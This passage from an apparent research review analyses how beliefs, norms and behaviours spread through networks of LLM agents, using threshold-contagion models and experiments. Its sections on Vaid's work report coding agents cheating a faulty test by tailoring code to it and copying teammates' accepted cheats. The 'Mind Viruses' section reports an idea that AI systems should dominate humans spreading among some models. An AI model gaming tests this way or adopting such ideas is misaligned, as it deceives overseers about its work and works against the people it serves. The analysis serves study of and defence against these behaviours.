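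*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to agents with some memory. The agents play the naming game, in which two agents each say one of two words and score points if the words match. An agent remembers both words from each of its last five conversations, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues stored the model's probabilities of choosing each word for every possible memory, and found that simulations using these values closely matched runs with the live model. Passaro and colleagues reused these tables, which cover four models and eleven pairs of words, to simulate up to 100,000 agents.

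Banerjee and Moghaddas instead called the model at every step of their simulations. A table of eleven stored probabilities per claim would have given the same result, because the prompt contained only the claim and a count from 0 to 10.

### Two contacts out of ten, twenty out of a hundred

The language model that Baumann and Starnini tested did not fit either of the usual assumptions in theories of threshold contagion, which are that agents respond to the number of contacts that have adopted a message or to the proportion that have. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

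The next table shows the point at which the model became more likely than not to share a post. The ranges cover the four posts in the study.

| Contacts | Share of them needed | Number of them needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 34% | 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 18% to 29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8% to 12% | 12 to 18 |

Persuading an agent with more contacts takes a larger number of them but a smaller share. A rule that requires a fixed share would therefore underestimate how easily hubs, the agents with many contacts, adopt a message, and a rule that requires a fixed number would overestimate it.

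### From one decision to a cascade

Baumann and Starnini then placed 1,000 agents on random graphs, with an average of two or five links per agent, and on preferential-attachment graphs, which have hubs. A random share of the agents started with the post. Each of the others decided whether to share it every time another of its contacts did, and an agent that shared the post never took it back.

An agent with *m* sharing contacts has therefore had *m* chances to share. If *f*(*m*, *k*) is its response when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared, the probability that it has shared by then is

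$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(j,k)\bigr)$$

For example, an agent might have a 20% chance of sharing after one contact shares and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance after a second contact shares. The probability that it has shared after both contacts do is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

The size of the cascade follows from the probability *q* that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that shares. Let ρ₀ be the share of agents that start with the post, *p*<sub>*k*</sub> the share with degree *k*, and *z* the average degree. Then

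$$q=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k \frac{k\,p_k}{z}\,A_k(q)$$

The weight is *kp*<sub>*k*</sub>/*z* because a link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent. *A*<sub>*k*</sub>(*q*) is the probability that an agent of degree *k* shares when each of its other *k* − 1 neighbours has done so with probability *q*. It is an average of *F* over the possible numbers of sharing neighbours. Starting at *q* = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives the level at which the cascade stops.

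This is a mean-field approximation that leaves out the neighbour at the other end of the link, so an agent's own influence can't return to it and be counted as outside support.

The equation, simulations with the measured response, and populations of 1,000 live agents largely agreed on how many agents a post reached and on the tipping point, the share of agents that must start the cascade for it to reach at least half the network. In the live populations, the tipping point was between 5.6% and 14.7% of agents on the graphs with hubs, and between 5.9% and 20.6% on the random graphs with five links per agent. Once the response is known, predicting the cascade on another graph takes no further queries, as long as the measurements cover the degrees in that graph.

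The close match with live agents is unsurprising, because each live decision was a separate query with the same prompt used in the measurements, so the two should differ only by chance. Yet one post, about defunding the police, spread slightly earlier among live agents than predicted. Small errors in the measured response might explain this, since they have the largest effect near the tipping point, but Baumann and Starnini do not establish the cause.

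### Why an average response gives the wrong cascade

Using one response curve for all agents would require fewer measurements than using a separate curve for each degree. Baumann and Starnini tested this by averaging the curves for all degrees in the graph, as functions of the share of contacts that had shared. On the graphs with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but contributed 94% of the curves. The average therefore resembled the response of a hub, which needs a smaller share of its contacts to adopt. It predicted that a post would take over the network when starting from 1% of agents or fewer, compared with between 4% and 13% under the full response.

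Weighting each curve by the number of agents with that degree reduced the average error in predicted reach across all posts and graphs from 14% of agents to 9%.

A response measured in a single large group did worse. Baumann and Starnini applied the curve for 155 contacts to every agent. When they read the curve by share of contacts, every graph tipped from 0.5% of agents, because one contact out of three is already a large share. When they read it by number, posts hardly spread beyond the agents that started with them, because most agents have too few contacts to reach the required number.

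The size and even the direction of these errors depend on the post, so no standard correction factor would fix them. The averaged response made most posts look too contagious, but on the sparsest graph it underestimated the reach of a post about gun rights by up to half of all agents.

### The content of a post as a shared factor

The gun post stood out because agents with few contacts needed very little persuasion to share it. The table gives the probability that an agent shares a post after one contact has shared it. The last column gives the reproduction number on a random regular graph of degree 3, where every agent has three links. It is the probability for agents with three contacts multiplied by 2, the number of further contacts a new adopter has.

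| Post | One of two contacts | One of three contacts | Reproduction number, degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 1.64 |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 0.46 |
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 0.40 |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | 0.04 |

When a single agent starts a post, three of the four posts always die out, but the gun post can spread through much of the network. A tester who pooled the four posts would miss this difference. The pooled data would show that one contact out of three persuades an agent 32% of the time, which gives a reproduction number of 0.64 and suggests that every post dies out. Pooling leads to the same error in the earlier example of copies that all accept or all refuse a claim, but here the probabilities come from a real model.

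Something similar happened in Baumann and Starnini's sparsest graph, where agents had two links on average. The gun post's reproduction number there was 0.79, because agents with four or more contacts rarely reacted to just one of them. That is close enough to 1 that a few starting agents could spread the post widely, and its reach jumped to 73% once about 1.6% of agents started with it. The reach of the other posts grew smoothly with the number of starting agents.

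These probabilities also show how similarly two agents would act. Suppose two agents see the same post, picked at random from the four, and one of each agent's three contacts shares it. Both agents would share the post 10% of the time if their decisions were independent across posts. The measured responses imply 19%, which is a correlation of 0.42. That is close to the 0.39 that Kohli found between different models' errors, but it falls to 0.07 without the gun post. Four opinions are far too few for a general estimate, and nobody has tested whether a reworded gun post would spread just as well.

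These results also depend on the temperature, which Baumann and Starnini set to 0.3. Low temperatures push probabilities towards 0 or 1. If the model was choosing between two one-word answers, the formula above implies that its 82% for the gun post would be about 61% at a temperature of 1, and its 2% for stopping migration would be about 24%. The correlation across the four posts would fall from 0.42 to about 0.07. An operator who lowers the temperature to make agents more predictable may therefore also make them more likely to accept or refuse the same messages.

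Banerjee and Moghaddas varied the claim, its source and the agent's instructions separately. Mistral-7B needed about 2 of its 10 peers to accept a forecast of 22°C before it was more likely than not to accept it too, about 5 for 35°C and almost 10 for 45°C. Qwen2.5-3B accepted a plausible forecast when 3 expert peers did, but needed more than 9 peers if they were known for spreading rumours. When its instructions described it as sceptical, it never accepted a claim, whatever its peers thought. When they described it as trusting and highly attuned to others, one peer was enough. Instructions can therefore also be a shared factor if an operator gives every agent the same ones.

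Testing a single new agent can also fail to reveal a shared tendency. In Flint and colleagues' study, four models had nearly the same preferences when choosing between "her" and "his" without any memory of earlier conversations. But populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 tended to settle on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on "his", because the models responded differently to their memories of earlier conversations. Such tendencies had more effect in larger groups. With GPT-4o and another pair of words, one word won 63% of runs in the smallest populations shown and all runs in the largest. Chance variation averages out as groups grow, so the model's tendency is more likely to determine the outcome.

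### Clustered and random graphs

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured an S-shaped response. A few accepting peers had little effect on the probability of adoption, but the probability rose steeply as more peers accepted. In the theory of threshold contagion, triangles in the network can help a message with this kind of response spread.

A simulation tested this with 30 agents that had six links each on average, and 12% of them believed the claim at the start. The claim reached an average of 67% of agents on a ring lattice, where the clustering coefficient was 0.60, and 43% on a random graph, where it was 0.20. The difference was smaller with Mistral-7B (83% and 65%) and with claims about commuting times (62% and 48%). Results from individual runs on the two networks overlapped a lot. In the main test, when one run from each network was picked at random, the claim reached more agents on the ring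 lattice about 68% of the time, counting ties as half.

The forecast in that test, 36°C, could either spread or fail. Clustering would make little difference with a much more plausible forecast, which nearly all agents would adopt on either graph, or with a much less plausible one, which hardly any would adopt.

The result may also partly reflect how quickly the claim spread. In this simulation, undecided agents got a new chance to adopt the claim at every step, even if none of their neighbours had changed their minds. An agent with a 5% chance per step has a 54% chance of adopting within the simulation's 15 steps. Since agents in this test never dropped the claim, some that held out on the random graph might have adopted it in a longer simulation. Baumann and Starnini's agents, by contrast, got a new chance only when another contact shared the post.

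Banerjee and Moghaddas also rescaled each agent's number of believing neighbours to a count out of ten. An agent with 2 believing neighbours out of 10 would therefore get the same prompt as one with 20 out of 100, although the posts study found that a model can react very differently to these situations. This is a minor problem when comparing a ring with a random graph of the same density, but it matters more for their other simulations, which used graphs with hubs.

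### Outcomes with two peaks and beliefs that last

On those graphs, when a forecast was of intermediate plausibility, typically either almost all the agents adopted it or few did, even across runs with the same claim and settings, so an average reach of 50% would describe hardly any of the runs.

Banerjee and Moghaddas interpret the two peaks as a sign that the network has two stable states. The peaks alone are weak evidence for this, because even a simple contagion that agents never drop has two typical outcomes when its reproduction number is above 1. It either dies out early or spreads widely.

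Their next experiment is better evidence because it allowed agents to change their minds. They measured a second response function, the probability that an agent keeps a belief given how many of its ten peers still hold it. In the simulation, they gradually increased the share of permanent believers, agents that never drop the claim, from 0 to 40%, and then reduced it to 0 again. It took some permanent believers to establish the claim, but once every agent had adopted it, they all kept it even after the last permanent believer was gone.

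The gap between the two paths was largest for the least plausible forecast, 45°C, where the area between them was about 0.25, compared with 0.07 for 22°C. Agents took longer to accept the implausible forecast, but once they all had, they held to it just as firmly.

However, nobody in this experiment argued against the claim, so the result doesn't show how well the belief would survive a correction. At full adoption, every agent read in its prompt that all ten of its peers still believed the claim. The result does show that a false belief may not fade by itself, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that agents in teams almost never dropped a false claim.

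### Tipping by a committed minority

Passaro and colleagues tested active opposition to an agreed word rather than to a factual claim. Each simulation started with 10,000 agents that had all agreed on one word and remembered only conversations in which both sides used it. A fixed share of committed agents then always said a second word. The researchers looked for the smallest share that overturned the agreed word in at least half of 200 runs.

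On a graph with hubs, where degrees ranged from 4 to 100, the median was 3% when the committed agents were at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. These medians cover all four models, all eleven word pairs and both directions of change.

These percentages differ mainly because hubs take part in more conversations. If each conversation takes place along a randomly chosen link, an agent's share of all conversations is proportional to its number of links. The last column of the next table gives the committed agents' estimated share of all link ends, calculated from the graphs' degree distributions.

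| Graph | Position of committed agents | Median share of agents needed | Their share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| With large hubs | Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| | Fewest links | 34.9% | about 17% |
| With few hubs | Hubs | 6.4% | about 13% |
| | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| | Fewest links | 15.4% | about 13% |

On each graph, the committed agents needed about the same share of the conversations wherever they were placed. Hubs therefore seem effective because they talk more, and their position adds little beyond that. An operator looking for this kind of attack should measure a group's share of the traffic, since counting its agents could be very misleading.

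Individual results differed widely from the medians, depending on the model and the words. For two pairs of words, Llama populations abandoned the agreed word in one direction without any committed agents. In 27 other conditions, at least 95% of agents had to be committed. The effect of the graph also depended on the model. Switching from a complete graph to a random regular graph of degree 4 lowered the median share of committed agents needed to displace the population's preferred word from 29% to 13% with Phi-4, but raised it from 24% to 31% with Llama.

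All these figures are for a choice between two words. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied populations with more than two words to choose from and found that committed agents can move a population in stages, through intermediate words that are easier to establish. A population that looks safe against a direct change may therefore still be vulnerable to a change made in stages.

### What happens when neighbours are reshuffled

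Passaro and colleagues also started populations with no agreed word and measured how long they took to settle on one. For three of the four models, this took longer on sparse graphs. The effect was largest for QwQ-32B, where 10,000 agents on a random regular graph with four links each took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as on a complete graph, depending on the words. With 16 links each, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama did not follow this pattern, and for three of its word pairs, populations settled faster the sparser the graph was.

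The simplest mean-field approximation can't explain any slowdown on a random regular graph. It assumes that neighbours' states are independent, so talking to a random neighbour is like talking to a random member of the population. The equations are then the same as for a complete graph, whatever the degree.

Passaro and colleagues tested how much correlation between neighbours mattered by reshuffling all the links before every conversation. Each agent kept its number of links but had new neighbours each time, so no two agents could influence each other repeatedly. They compared this with fixed neighbours on the graph with large hubs, in 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement. Reshuffling made agreement faster in 31 of them and slower in only 3. The median time fell by 14% overall, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. Fixed neighbours often agree among themselves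 on a word that the rest of the population doesn't use, and these differences take time to resolve.

But fixed neighbours can also make agreement possible. Llama populations of 1,000 or more agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement on a complete graph. On a random regular graph of degree 4, they reached agreement in every run, after a median of 64 to 79 rounds, with each agent averaging two conversations per round. Reshuffling the links of that graph prevented agreement in every run. Populations choosing between a control pair of words reached agreement under all these conditions, so reshuffling does not prevent agreement in general.

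Flint and colleagues' analysis of well-mixed populations helps explain this. For "young" and "old", neither word was clearly stable as a consensus, so a few agents that used the other word would not reliably adopt the majority's. With fixed neighbours, a small group can keep reinforcing one word, and agreement can spread from there. But Llama populations also failed to choose between "more" and "less", and for that pair fixed neighbours led to agreement in only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with larger populations.

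The graph can change which word wins, though this happened in only 2 of the 42 combinations. Populations of GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he" nearly always settled on "she" when the graph was complete. On the random regular graph, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

Despite these results, the mean-field equation works for shared posts, probably because an agent in that simulation shares a post once and never takes it back. The equation also leaves out the neighbour that the post came from, which removes the main way an agent could influence itself through others. In the naming game, the same two agents can keep changing each other's choices, so a mean-field calculation is riskier for agents that keep revising their views together.

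### Written arguments, memory and mixed models

The models in these three studies are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the measured probabilities may not apply to current ones, but the approach can work with newer models. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, fitted a response function to live groups of agents that had different personas and sent each other short written arguments. One test used 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The fitted function predicted their opinions one round ahead with 80% to 82% accuracy, on a scale where assuming that nobody changes their mind scores 50%. Given only the opening opinions, it predicted opinions over the whole discussion with 67% to 70% accuracy.

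Longer-range predictions are harder partly because the groups are unpredictable. In the main experiments, with smaller models, El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same members, links and question, and the runs often ended differently. Their function still predicted how often each type of outcome would occur, with an average error of about 3 to 5 percentage points. A measured response may therefore be more useful for estimating the odds of a cascade than for predicting a particular one.

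In the same study, agents with the right answer to a mathematics problem influenced others more than agents with the wrong one. A simulation can't capture this difference if it is built on responses to a prompt that gives only the number of agreeing contacts. It may overestimate how far an error spreads among agents that see each other's reasons, though it could underestimate the spread if the argument for the error is persuasive.

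Another gap is that none of these studies varied how much the agents remembered. The agents in the two studies of posts and forecasts had no memory, and those in the naming game always remembered five conversations. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) varied the length of memory among 16 live agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a memory of two conversations, groups on graphs with short paths settled after 419 conversations on average, and groups on more clustered graphs after 926. With a memory of ten, the groups on more clustered graphs settled sooner, after an average of 190 conversations compared with 615 for those on graphs with short paths.

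In that study, a group has settled when the number of words in use stops falling, and the clustered groups often settled with several words still in use. Passaro and colleagues' ranking of graphs by speed has been tested only for a memory of five and might not hold for other memory lengths.

Each simulated population in the three studies also ran on a single model. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven models changed their answers after reading a different answer and explanation from another agent. The small model gpt-oss-20b was 17% to 79% less susceptible to other models than to its own copies, depending on the task. Llama-70B was 13% to 27% more susceptible to other models. Measurements among copies of one model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how susceptible agents are in a mixed team.

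A model's confidence is a poor substitute for measuring how it responds to peers. Gemma-27B gave the same answer every time to 99.95% of questions about sarcasm when working alone, yet it was among the models most easily swayed by a disagreeing peer. The model receiving a message generally affected the outcome more than the one sending it, so giving each receiving model its own response function would be a reasonable first step in simulating teams of different models. However, Laustsen and colleagues found that the particular pairing of sender and receiver also matters.

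The assumption that agents decide independently is the hardest to test, because it is built into the simulations. Once the claim and the number of contacts who have adopted it are fixed, each agent's decision is a separate random draw. This was also true of Baumann and Starnini's live agents, so we can't tell from the agreement between the simulations and the live runs whether agents in real systems decide independently. As with the bounds on reach, a researcher could account for some of the dependence between agents by simulating each claim and wording separately, with its own measured response, and averaging the results.

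## Controlled experiments with live agents

Experimenters can connect live agents, plant a message in one of them and let the others read what their neighbours write. If they also randomise which agents see the message, they can distinguish copying from cases where agents running on the same model produce the same idea independently. These experiments are expensive, so most cover only a few networks or tasks.

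### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 coding agents, all running on gpt-5.6-luna. The programming problem had a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and the agents' instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. Each network also had 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code, which left 191 live agents. No label showed whether anyone's code had passed.

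The rise in cheating from 11% to 30% came from networks in which the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents without one.

The planted cheater can't have caused most of the cheating in the first round, because only its six neighbours could see its code, and they make up at most 3% of the live agents. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can also prompt cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of them cheated without having seen anyone else cheat, compared with none of the agents shown an empty record.

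The distance cheating could travel gives a second check on whether it came from one agent. In half of the designs, the links formed a triangular grid, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. In four rounds, cheating that starts with one agent can spread at most four links, which puts 6 + 12 + 18 + 24 = 60 agents within range, or 24% of the network. Cheating reached 26% of agents on these grids, more than a single source would typically allow even if every agent in range had copied immediately. The experiment shows cheating growing in a population where many agents started cheating independently, so its 30% figure does not measure how far cheating spreads from one agent.

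The task mattered even more than the neighbours. In the networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions from live agents involved cheating, although a planted agent was cheating in the same way. The problem therefore influenced all the copies alike. The comparison between 44% and 2% probably pools both problems, which would exaggerate the effect of neighbours, because agents on the second problem rarely had a cheating neighbour and would not have cheated anyway.

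The results also cover fewer networks than they appear to, since Vaid reports each round's share for 764 agents, the live population of four networks. The smaller experiments provide stronger causal evidence because they assigned exposure directly.

### What one exposure does to different models

In one experiment, agents opened a record of their teammates' work that showed zero, one, two or three cheats marked as accepted. Each condition had 78 agents.

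| Model | No cheat in view | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For all three models, the first cheat accounted for most of the increase in the probability of cheating. On a graph with six links per agent, a new adopter has five other neighbours to influence. Multiplying five by the increase from the first cheat gives a rough reproduction number of 2.6 for gpt-5.6-luna, 3.9 for gpt-4.1 and 2.1 for gpt-5.6-terra. A population of copies of any one of these models should therefore spread an accepted cheat widely, at least on problems like these.

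The high starting rate of cheating in gpt-5.6-luna came largely from one sentence in its instructions saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. An operator who gives every agent the same careless sentence can therefore cause many of them to start cheating independently.

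Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. These cases were 14 problems repeated six times. If all 84 were independent, the model's rate of copying would be below 3.5% with 95% confidence, and its reproduction number on the same graph would be below 0.2. If copies of the model tend to act alike on a given problem, there are effectively only 14 observations, and the model could still cheat on up to 19% of problems. All the copies in a network might then cheat together on those problems.

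Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's resistance on one set of tasks is weak evidence of its resistance on another.

Small changes to the message also affected how often agents copied cheats. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer checked each submission, it approved only one cheat out of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. The reviewer left rejected code on the record, where every reader could still see how to pass the test.

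### Clustered and random links

In Vaid's networks with random links, 34% of agents were cheating by the end, compared with 26% in the clustered grids. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulation, by contrast, clustering helped a false forecast spread.

Chance could explain the disagreement. Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect this difference, and judging by the agent counts, each figure seems to come from just two networks. The results of individual simulation runs also overlapped a lot.

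If both results are real, the most likely explanation is that the agents in the two studies respond differently to repeated exposure. Suppose three gpt-5.6-terra agents receive three exposures to an accepted cheat between them. If each agent sees one cheat, the expected number of cheaters is 3 × 0.58 = 1.74. If one agent sees all three and the others see none, it is 0.68 + 2 × 0.17 = 1.02. Triangles concentrate exposures on the same agents, so they lead to fewer cheaters with this model. The agents in the simulation had an S-shaped response. An agent that adopts a behaviour after three exposures, but not after one or two, needs those exposures to be concentrated, so triangles help the behaviour spread.

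The simulation also ran longer, for 15 steps compared with Vaid's four rounds. Spread that depends on several neighbours moves slowly from one neighbourhood to the next, so four rounds may have been too few for any advantage of triangles to appear.

Multiple starting points probably reduced the difference between Vaid's random and grid networks. Cheating that starts with one agent can reach up to 6 + 30 + 150 = 186 others within three rounds when links are random, against 36 on the grid, so from a single source it should have spread much faster in the random networks. But about 20 live agents per network were already cheating in the first round, and long distances between agents matter much less when a behaviour starts in that many places.

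A better test would use a model and a problem on which it never cheats unprompted, start the cheating with one agent, and run many networks of each kind for longer. Measuring beforehand how the same model responds to one, two and three unlabelled cheats would give a prediction to check.

### When a rule decides who adopts

Niu and colleagues found a clean effect of the graph with six copies of grok-4.3. Their experiment doesn't measure how gullible the model is, because the agents were supposed to go with the more reliable source and answer "unsure" if there was a tie. The reliability scores on the agents' private evidence were 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90, and a neighbour's false report always showed 0.80.

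The model followed this rule in all 420 decisions, so the outcome did not depend on chance, and only the two weak agents, at 0.74 and 0.78, could adopt the claim.

The averages can be calculated from the design without running a language model. Niu and colleagues rotated the reliability values around the ring and made each agent the source equally often. If the values keep their listed order, the two weak agents always sit side by side, and there are six equally common arrangements. The table shows how many agents other than the source adopt the claim in each arrangement. Positions are counted in steps around the ring from the source.

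| Position of the two weak agents | Ring (degree 2) | Degree 4 | Complete graph (degree 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average share of the five agents | 20% | 33% | 33% |

These match the reported averages exactly. On the ring, the claim fails to spread in two arrangements because resistant agents separate the source from both weak agents. At degree 4, the claim can always reach each weak agent from the source or through the other weak agent, so every weak agent adopts it and a fifth link adds no more adopters.

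Adoption per contact stays at one third for the same reason. Two of the six agents are weak, and every agent takes every position equally often, so on average a third of the source's neighbours are weak on any graph.

Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following. If an operator can attach honest reliability scores to reports and the agents obey a rule this strictly, the operator can calculate before running the system how far a false claim will spread. The result does not show how often grok-4.3 would accept a false claim that came without a score.

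### Passing through an intermediary

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents holding them to pass them on. Six agents shared a coding project and could write to one another. One of them held the idea from the start and could only send messages. Another agent counted as an adopter only if its private memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

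Spread varied greatly by model and by idea. Concern for whale welfare spread among copies of both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The measure can be misleading, since DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on another idea, apparently because it failed to write to its memory file.

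Adoption fell sharply when the first agent could write to only one teammate, which could then write to the other four. That teammate usually didn't pass the idea on.

Given this drop, high reach in the fully connected teams may not mean that adopters persuaded others. The first agent in those teams wrote to all five teammates itself and could keep writing throughout the run. If each teammate adopts with probability 0.8, four adopt on average even if no adopter persuades anyone else. An idea can therefore reach most of a small, fully connected team even when its reproduction number among ordinary agents is well below 1, and such an idea would not spread far in a larger network.

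Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran a chain of meetings between pairs of agents to measure transmission at each hop. They erased the conversation after each meeting, so a message could travel further only through files the agent had saved. The messages in this test were requests for agents to perform some action and tell others.

The first agent spread the message in 61% of its meetings. Later carriers that had saved the message in their standing instructions, which they read at the start of every session, spread it in 55%. Those that had saved it in another file spread it in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. Later carriers averaged about 50% overall, since 88% of the attempts came from those that had saved it in their standing instructions. At that rate, the number of carriers would grow if each met more than two new agents.

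Accepting a message and passing it on are thus separate steps, and memory affects the second. Agents carrying the message also passed it on less when they had work to do, mainly because they focused on their tasks and forgot it. Most experiments on spread give agents little else to do, so they may overestimate how much messages spread.

A model's susceptibility to one message did not predict its susceptibility to another. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the idea of AI dominance in the teams, was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted in both, and when the researchers made it the first carrier, it deleted the message and warned its partner.

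### What gets lost on the way

Useful information also has to remain intact as it passes through several agents. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams built on four small or older models. They gave one agent in a team an important requirement with a unique identifier and checked how far the identifier travelled through the team. In a converging graph, several agents report to one that merges their work.

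| Model | Average share of the way travelled: chain | Converging graph | Lost per hop: chain | Converging graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 82% | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76% | 49% | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 21% | 40% | 65% |

Small losses at each hop add up. If hops fail independently, information relayed by GPT-4.1 mini has a 42% chance of surviving five hops in a chain, compared with 86% for Qwen. In fully connected teams, every model scored 100% because no agent had to relay information.

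The extra loss in converging graphs arises mostly where an agent merges several reports. In one example, a data engineering agent merged reports from three colleagues, one of whom had said that the team must keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The agent's plan mentioned neither requirement, and someone checking the plan alone would have found nothing obviously missing.

Mazumder and colleagues examined 47 losses of this kind and found no word of the identifier in any of the merged texts. The missing identifiers were therefore probably not reworded, though the requirement itself may occasionally have survived without its identifier. In 22 other failures the information never reached the merging agent, and in 21 of those the first agent had not mentioned it to anyone.

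These losses conflict with the assumption of a constant transmission probability. An agent was more likely to pass on a requirement when it received a single input than when it received competing inputs. In the independent cascade model, however, hearing from other agents never makes a given contact less effective.

The same bottleneck may also stop errors. In a second set of tasks, Mazumder and colleagues gave one agent a false fact and measured the share of later responses that treated it as true. For all four models, the share was lowest in converging graphs. For Llama, it was 26% in converging graphs and 56% in chains, and for GPT-4.1 mini, it was 7% and 19%. The differences between graphs were statistically significant only for Llama.

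Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for a particular graph, so chains and converging graphs had different tasks. This may account for some of the difference between them in both comparisons. The trace evidence about merging is more convincing because it shows that the information was in one agent's report but missing from the next agent's text.

A message can also keep spreading while its content changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed some ideas for ten hops in their chain of pairs. One began as an argument for AI rights. After several hops, agents had dropped the position on rights but were still passing on a custom of treating the next agent as real and keeping a record of it. A message about American dominance turned into a remark about the Linux computers the agents were running on. In such cases, agents passed the message on at almost the same rate, even though the original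 idea had nearly disappeared.

The measured reach of these messages would be large if an experimenter counted the agents that pass something on, but small if the experimenter counted those that hold the original view. An engineer's choice between these counts depends on the harm. A false contract date is harmless once agents have garbled it beyond recognition, but a habit of interrupting colleagues with pointless messages wastes their time whatever the messages contain.

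Vaid's results on hand-overs also show that one summary can remove most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. The notes might well have carried over a specific false claim, however.

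### Which graphs help the truth

*Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) studied how correct answers spread among 100 copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The agents received different documents and exchanged answers for ten rounds. At least 35 agents had a document containing the correct answer, while others could have a wrong, incomplete or empty one. Each agent chose between a correct answer, a false answer and "don't know".

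Correct answers spread best on networks whose degrees follow a power law, which have a few large hubs, and less well on ordinary random graphs. But the advantage depends on whether the hubs have correct documents. Giving the correct documents to influential agents raised the final share of correct answers, while giving them to agents with little influence hardly changed it. When the researchers distributed the documents at random, the results varied more on the networks with hubs than on chains or trees, presumably because a hub with a wrong document spreads its error just as efficiently.

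Placing a stronger model at the hubs also helped. An engineer who can choose where to put the best sources and models would therefore benefit from starting with the agents that have the most readers. If nobody knows in advance which sources are right, hubs make the outcome depend more on chance.

The content of agents' messages also affected how unpredictable the outcome was. When agents exchanged only answers to questions about news events, an average of 59% were right at the end, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. That is close to the 49 points expected if every network ended up entirely right or entirely wrong. When each message could also contain up to 50 tokens of text, the average rose only to 62%, but the standard deviation fell to 4 points. Without the text, whichever answer got ahead seems to have taken over. Adding text had a much weaker effect for questions about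 facts that had changed since the model's training, where the standard deviation was still 32 points.

Jain and colleagues also fitted a mean-field equation to the first 150 interactions in a network of 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents. Its predictions for later interactions correlated at about 0.9 with the actual shares. This is weak evidence that the predictions were accurate, because two curves that both rise smoothly will correlate strongly even if one is consistently too high.

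Comparing graphs fairly requires giving agents the same number of links in each. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) does this to compare how long groups of 100 agents take to agree on different networks. Each agent has 19 links in every network except a complete graph. Among the 19-link networks, the clustering coefficient ranges from 0.01 to 0.98, and the longest distance between two agents ranges from two hops to seven. One agent at a time reconsiders its yes-or-no opinion, and the time to consensus is the number of steps until all 100 agree.

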